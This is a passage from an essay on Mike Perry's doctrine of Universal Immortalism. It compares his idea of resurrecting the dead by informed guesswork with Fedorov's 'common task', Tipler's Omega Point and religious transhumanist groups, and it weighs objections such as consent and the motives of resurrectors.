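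Under Perry's theory, a captive would have some chance of waking up free, whatever her captor did, if kind beings elsewhere built a free continuer who remembered being her. But cruel beings could also build captive continuers of happy people, so the outcome again depends on how common each kind of maker is. Even if endless misery has a probability of zero, a billion years of misery is still possible. Perry accepts that such things must happen somewhere, and compares their rarity to that of air freezing solid in a bonfire.

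### People who would rather stay dead

Perry recognizes that some people might not want even a kind resurrection, and guesses that those who reject any chance of coming back far outnumber cryonicists. He describes a cryonicist's wife who had regarded a long life as "an extended prison sentence". She eventually signed up for cryonics at her husband's urging, and later felt an unfamiliar happiness while looking at azaleas on a walk.

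She changed her mind, but Perry also has a solution for people who never do. If someone does not want to survive, he says, that person probably has a possible continuer who does, and he hopes kind resurrectors will create that continuer. He compares the result to a suicidal person who later reconsiders.

The two cases differ in an important way, because the person who reconsiders has had the chance to refuse, whereas the resurrectors would be choosing a version of the dead person who already agreed with them. Perry also suggests that future medicine may treat the feeling that death is acceptable as a symptom of illness, in which case hardly any refusal could count. He does hope that changes to people's minds and bodies will be subject to "the wishes of the participant", but the dead can't express new wishes until someone has revived them. Turchin's paper treats resurrection against a person's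 will as an unsolved ethical problem. Respecting clear refusals made in life would be a modest safeguard, but it would mean giving up the claim that everyone should return.

### Former humans or a superintelligence?

Perry expects former humans to revive the dead, and he pictures them in a scene set a few hundred years from now. They spend much of their time as programs in a large computer and move into artificial bodies when needed. They find an ancient spacecraft full of cryonics patients, revive most of them, and plan to reinvent the missing memories of those too badly damaged for ordinary revival.

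Artificial intelligence has a supporting role in the book. Perry discusses the Singularity, a predicted point when superhuman intelligence, either artificial or artificially assisted, transforms human life. He also expects new minds to have artificial bodies and allows that other species might carry out resurrections, but he does not put a single machine in charge of reviving everyone.

Some later summaries attribute to Perry a view closer to Turchin's. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's biography *Mike Perry (1947–2026)*, which the group also prints beside the recording of Perry's talk on parallel recreation, credits him with the idea that "a future superintelligence" could resurrect everyone through simulations and "information-recovery techniques". Turchin says in the talk *You only live twice* that an advanced AI could revive the dead by simulating the whole of human history. Perry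 proposed informed guesswork because he thought much of the information was beyond recovery.

The difference matters for the argument about kindness because former humans would remember having been mortal, and many would have their own dead to think of. An AI that had never been human would lack those ties, so Perry would have to rely entirely on its curiosity and willingness to cooperate, which are the parts of his argument that protect the powerless least.

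### Why act, if it will happen anyway?

If resurrection is inevitable, the overweight gourmand who saw no point in dieting seems to have no reason to choose cryonics either. Perry develops this objection through Hank, a healthy retiree who enjoys golf, lovemaking and wine with his friends. Hank has no particular reason to think resurrectors working by guesswork would bring him back impotent or with stomach ulcers, so he decides to save the money and have an ordinary burial.

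Perry replies that Hank will not be content with golf for ever. As Hank develops, he will grow more interested in his own history and wish his memories had a real link to the events. Guesswork can restore who Hank is (the User), but it damages his ties to the world (the Interface). Perry also conjectures that resurrectors will be better disposed towards people who chose preservation. Yet he grants that people who return through guesswork would suffer no particular hardship from it at first, so Hank could reasonably decide that a distant regret is not worth the trouble of avoiding.

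Another objection is that if none of Hank's friends chooses cryonics, he might come back long before they do, whereas a general resurrection could restore them all together. Perry admits that this objection is hard to answer.

His better argument is that freezing keeps options open, since relatives can bury or cremate a frozen body later but can't preserve one that has already been cremated. This argument gets stronger the more Hank doubts the rest of Perry's system, because preservation may be his only chance if the guesswork method fails. Even the American physicians who answered the 2026 survey disagreed about how good that chance is. The neurosurgeons gave a median estimate of 72 per cent, nearly three times the figure for the whole group, according to Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds*.

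The resurrectors could raise the same objection as Hank and ask why they should revive anyone if every dead person will wake somewhere regardless. Perry's answer is partly personal. He says he has "a strong interest" in bringing people back himself, by whatever methods prove feasible and appropriate. A person who wants to be a benefactor doesn't lose that wish because somebody else might also help.

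Still, reviving the dead helps them only if it makes some difference to them. The sleep experiment suggests how it could. If the frequencies of good and bad awakenings are well defined, someone who dies has better prospects when more of the beings able to revive them choose to do it kindly.

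## Fedorov's cosmism, the Society for Universal Immortalism and transhumanism

The Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) believed that people should revive the dead because children owe it to their parents. Perry says he modelled the moral outlook of *Forever for All* on Fedorov's. Fedorov was a self-taught, travelling schoolteacher who became librarian of the Rumyantsev Museum in Moscow, where he lived ascetically and gave his spare money to poor students. His ideas started Russian cosmism, a loose movement whose members wanted humanity to overcome death and spread into space. His most famous pupil was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a pioneer of the theory of space flight.

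### The common task

In Fedorov's plan, the living resurrect their parents, the parents help to resurrect the grandparents, and so on until everyone who ever lived is alive again. The resurrectors need not be blood relatives, because Fedorov regarded all people as spiritual kin. He called this work the "common task" and believed it would unite humanity in lasting peace. He liked the idea of turning weapons on nature instead of on other people, and one of his favourite examples was a series of American experiments in the 1890s in which people fired cannons into clouds to try to make rain.

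New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* quotes Nikolai Peterson, a follower who heard Fedorov dismiss the French Revolution's ideals of freedom, equality and brotherhood as shallow. Fedorov thought brotherhood should come first, because demanding freedom or equality does not make people brothers. In his view, people who love one another as brothers do not envy someone who rises above them, and that person tries to bring the others up to his level. Peterson says he was committed to the universal resurrection as soon as he heard of it.

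Fedorov was a devout Christian, but he thought God had left the work of resurrecting the dead to humans. He reasoned that if God raised the dead himself, the abilities he gave humans would be superfluous, and if the resurrection had to happen in another world, this world would be a mistake. Croft (2025), in *Universal Salvation*, interprets the plan as a way for people to save their ancestors from Judgment Day by reviving them.

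The chain of generations helps with a problem in Perry's account, which is that curiosity gives advanced beings little reason to revive a prehistoric woman who left no trace. In Fedorov's plan, her children would already be alive again and would want her back. They would also remember something about her, although if resurrectors had filled in the children's memories by guesswork, some of their memories of her would be guesses too.

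### Running history backwards

Fedorov was more interested in the duty to resurrect the dead than in how to do it, but he did propose a method. Death scatters the atoms of a body. He reasoned that if scientists could measure the current position and motion of every particle, they could use Newton's laws to work out where it had been, much as astronomers calculate the dates of ancient eclipses. They could then find each dead person's atoms and put them back in place. Fedorov also wondered whether atoms might carry individual marks that would make them easier to sort.

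As Perry points out, this was consistent with the physics of Fedorov's day. Newton's laws also work backwards in time, and they put no limit on how exact a measurement can be. An error of a millionth of a metre per second in an atom's speed would grow to about three kilometres over a century, but a nineteenth-century physicist could hope that better instruments would reduce the error without limit.

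Quantum mechanics ended that hope. The uncertainty in a particle's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum is always at least ħ/2, a tiny fixed quantity. Suppose a carbon atom from someone's brain has drifted for a century without hitting anything. If a scientist locates it to within a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom, its speed is uncertain by about 26 metres per second, so its position one second earlier is uncertain by about 26 metres. A rougher measurement of position allows a better measurement of speed, but even the best compromise leaves the atom's position a century ago uncertain by about four metres. That is far too imprecise for rebuilding a brain, and real atoms also collide constantly, which magnifies the errors.

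This means that nobody can count on calculating what surviving bones and letters leave out, though people can still learn about the past from them without tracing their atoms. Perry calls Fedorov's view "accessible determinism", meaning that the past is fixed and people can recover it in full. Many-worlds quantum mechanics is also deterministic, but Perry describes its determinism as inaccessible.

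Fedorov also seems to have overlooked the likelihood that the same atoms belonged to different people at different times, and two people can't both get the same atom back. Interchangeability solves this problem, because any carbon atom will do as well as the original. But tracing the original atoms was also supposed to show how to arrange them, and replacement atoms don't provide that information. Perry's parallel recreation uses informed guesses instead.

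### What Perry kept

Perry thinks he can remove God from Fedorov's system without much damage, and he cites a 1976 study by Taras Zakydalsky as a precedent. Fedorov had already given the practical work to humans. God mainly supplied reassurance and an example, since the Christian Trinity showed that separate persons could live for ever, united in love. Perry instead expects enlightened self-interest to keep immortals in harmony.

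I think he gives up more by relying on self-interest than by leaving out God.

A son who loves his father has a reason to revive him even if the father can offer nothing in return, whereas Perry's resurrectors have to expect some benefit.

The debt to parents also requires resurrecting those particular people. A son owes life to the man who raised him, and if resurrectors rebuild that man partly by guesswork, the son faces the same doubt that Bob had about Alice. Unless Perry's reply to Bob satisfies the son, he still owes the debt.

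Like Perry, Fedorov wanted to restore bad people along with good ones and regarded an evil nature as a curable affliction. Perry's doctrine covers more kinds of creature. In his 2012 talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, he said that he really meant all sentient beings, including "the cats and the dogs and the fleas that bite them", and left the details for others to work out.

Fedorov and Perry differ most over what to do now. Perry proposes biostasis as a new common task, but Fedorov died decades before cryonics began. About 50 million people died each year when Perry was writing, and storing a head typically cost $50,000. Preserving everyone who died would therefore have cost $2.5 trillion a year, which Perry puts at about a tenth of the world's output in 1995. He expects that mass use would lower the price, but he admits that the plan is "another dream at this stage". Only about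 seven hundred people had signed up by 2000. Even if the whole world took part, the plan could not preserve people who were already dead, whom Fedorov's task was to bring back.

### Tipler's Omega Point

Tipler dedicates *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) to his wife's grandparents who were killed by the Nazis. He writes that they hoped for the universal resurrection, and promises to show that their hope will be fulfilled "near the End of Time".

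He means this almost literally. In his model, intelligent life has spread throughout the universe by the time the universe stops expanding and collapses. The collapse releases more and more energy, so computers can run faster and faster. If one step of a calculation takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, infinitely many steps fit into one second. The beings inside the computers would therefore experience endless life, even though the universe would end. Tipler calls the final state the Omega Point, a term he takes from the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and identifies it with God. Close to the end, the computers would have room to simulate every possible human being, including everyone who had ever died.

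Perry took a good deal from this, including the idea of guessing, as a last resort, when the record is gone. When someone at the 2012 talk asked Perry how his doctrine related to Tipler's, he called the two "pretty consistent", but said that Tipler seemed tied to one physical theory and had never shown any interest in cryonics. That lack of interest makes sense on Tipler's view, because computers that simulate everyone would not need a frozen brain.

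Tipler's Omega Point theory requires the universe to collapse eventually. In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes a collapse look unlikely. Perry needs only a universe that can store ever more information. If ours can't, he hopes that immortals in some other universe will revive us there. This makes his doctrine less vulnerable to new findings in cosmology, but also harder to test, because astronomers could hardly rule out such immortals in every other universe.

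### From the Order to the Society

Perry also tried to give the doctrine an institution. He reports in the book that an Order of Universal Immortalism began in 1990 inside the Society for Venturism, an American organisation of cryonicists. A mailing-list post, *David Pizer and his Venturist Society*, calls Venturism "a real religion" with tax-exempt status and names Perry as its secretary. Members carried cards to show that cryonics was their sincere religion, hoping this would prevent delays in freezing them. That worry was reasonable after the fight over Dora Kent's head, but the post's writer knew of no case that had tested the protection.

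The later Society for Universal Immortalism seems to have had a separate beginning. In *Transhumanist Church*, Croft (2023) says he launched a website in mid-2003 to announce a religious transhumanist organisation that would combine elements of Venturism with early twentieth-century American religious humanism. One of Venturism's founding members then joined, and the members voted to rename their group the Society for Universal Immortalism. Croft does not name the new member or date the vote. The description of a radio interview broadcast on 29 January 2005 calls Perry the Society's president, so the new name was probably in use by then, unless the description was written later.

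Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. R. Michael Perry* describes Perry as a cofounder of the Society as well as its president. This would be consistent with Croft's account if Perry helped turn the church into the Society, but neither source says he did. The sources also don't connect the Society with the Order of 1990, though the two shared a name and a leading member.

The Lifeboat Foundation describes the Society's purpose as the hope that science will eventually resurrect everyone who has ever lived. The Society's fuller principles, its size and what its members did together remain unclear, as does whether it continued after Perry's death. Croft says he is no longer active in it.

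Other groups left more of a record than the Society. In *A Brief History of Religious Transhumanism*, Cannon (2017) reports that fourteen people founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006, and that it had over 700 members by 2017. Fourteen people also founded the Christian Transhumanist Association, in 2015, and it had over 400 members by 2017. Cannon begins his account of the technological side with Fedorov but mentions neither Perry nor the Society. The history is very short, but Cannon was Perry's friend, so the omission suggests that the Society was never prominent.

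### "Raise the dead"

Perry was more visible in other people's organisations. He belonged to several, and he advised the Mormon Transhumanist Association and spoke at its conferences, although he told Cannon he leaned towards atheism. Croft compares the Mormon practice of baptising living people on behalf of the dead to Fedorov's plan, because in both the living work for the salvation of their ancestors.

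In the 2012 talk, Perry started from Christian atheism, the position that there is no personal God but that the Christian ethic of brotherly love is valid. He found it incomplete because it accepts death. He had once expected people with such views to be excited by cryonics, but they usually weren't interested. He offered Universal Immortalism as the missing part. On this view, God can be a name for brotherly love.

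Perry described Jesus as an incredible human being and a "pioneer transhumanist immortalist", but acknowledged that people on another planet could arrive at the same philosophy without him. He pointed out that Jesus told his followers to raise the dead without telling them to call on a higher power to do it. Perry thought people should take this instruction more literally as technology improves.

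This is a strained reading of the Bible. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus gives the disciples power over disease shortly before he tells them to raise the dead, so he is hardly leaving them to find their own method. This reading is more promising as a way of talking to Christians, and it follows the advice in Perry's book to present life extension in terms that fit people's existing beliefs. Perry suggests that believers could think of the soul as information, like a program that can be lost and then restored.

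Some Christian theology comes close to this. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) discusses the theologian Ted Peters, who argues that the idea of the soul as a separate spiritual substance is unscriptural. Peters describes one alternative in which the soul is the working of the body and brain, and ends at death. Christians who believe this need a resurrection as much as Perry does. But Peters also thinks the soul involves a person's relationship with God, and for someone who thinks God has to take part, a record of a brain would not be enough to restore that relationship.

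### Living longer, or bringing everyone back

Most transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and brain, are not religious. Hughes reports surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2004 and 2005, which drew more than 1,100 responses. About 62 per cent of respondents were secular and 24 per cent religious or spiritual. Eighty per cent thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years, and 81 per cent said their ethics favoured the well-being of all sentient beings. Seventy-eight per cent said they would consider having their minds uploaded to computers if there were no other way to continue as a conscious person.

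Many of them therefore already held views close to parts of Perry's system. Yet none of the ten attitudes they shared most widely concerned bringing back the dead. This doesn't show that they rejected the idea, but it evidently wasn't one of the movement's defining ideas.

Perry had met this narrower outlook before. Alan Harrington, who gave immortalism its modern meaning, thought research on ageing far more promising than cryonics. Harrington died in 1997 and had an ordinary burial. Perry objected that Harrington's approach offered nothing to people who were already dying.

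Someone who wants longer life only for the living could answer that the dead are not suffering and can wait. Perry can accept much of this, since he thinks their loss is temporary and sets no date for their return. Both would support research on ageing today. They would disagree about whether to freeze people who die before that research succeeds, and about whether any work would remain once nobody else was dying.

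The same difference appears in the churches that Perry joined. Terasem, which Martine Rothblatt founded in 2004, teaches that death is optional and that God is technological, according to Cannon. Bill Faloon and Saul Kent, Dora Kent's son, founded the Church of Perpetual Life. New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *Bill Faloon and Saul Kent, Major Figures in Cryonics Movement* reports that they bought a former Baptist church in Hollywood, Florida, for $880,000 in 2013 and held monthly meetings there with a guest speaker and a social hour.

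That church claims Fedorov as one of its prophets and still uses his phrase "Common Task". Live Forever Club's *Church Of Perpetual Life* lists the "Common Task of Humanity" among the church's purposes and describes it as developing technology to make life last. But it gives the church's mission as the radical extension of healthy human life, a much more modest goal than resurrecting everyone's ancestors. It also refers to a Creator's plan, where Perry would have referred only to human effort.

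Perry's book still has some readers among transhumanists. In 2025 Croft reported that a philosophy reading group planned to discuss it after finishing a book by Robert Ettinger.

### Religion in scientific dress

Some scholars of religion argue that transhumanism is itself a faith that gives religious hopes such as salvation a technological form. Perry was open about the religious side of his views, though he thought the label mattered little. He was an ordained minister of Venturism who conducted weddings and memorial services, and he introduced the subject of his 2012 talk as a religious philosophy. The Mormon Transhumanist Association remembers him as an advocate of a "techno-psycho-cyber-heaven".

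He is right that calling a doctrine religious doesn't make it false. A critic could still say that Perry believed it because he needed to, and could find some support for that charge in his book. To explain why so few people want cryonics, he uses terror management theory, developed by the psychologist Sheldon Solomon and his colleagues. According to the theory, people protect themselves from the terror of knowing they will die by holding to a worldview that their culture supports, and they defend it when something reminds them of death. Perry thinks this is why many people resist the idea that science might save them.

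But the theory also applies to immortalists. Someone who spends decades looking after frozen patients has as much reason as anyone to want a worldview that keeps the terror away. Perry's defence is that he offers working hypotheses, not dogmas. That fairly describes his hopes for cryonics, since a successful or failed revival would be direct evidence about them. It fits the UI assumptions less well, because he adopts them partly for the comfort they bring.
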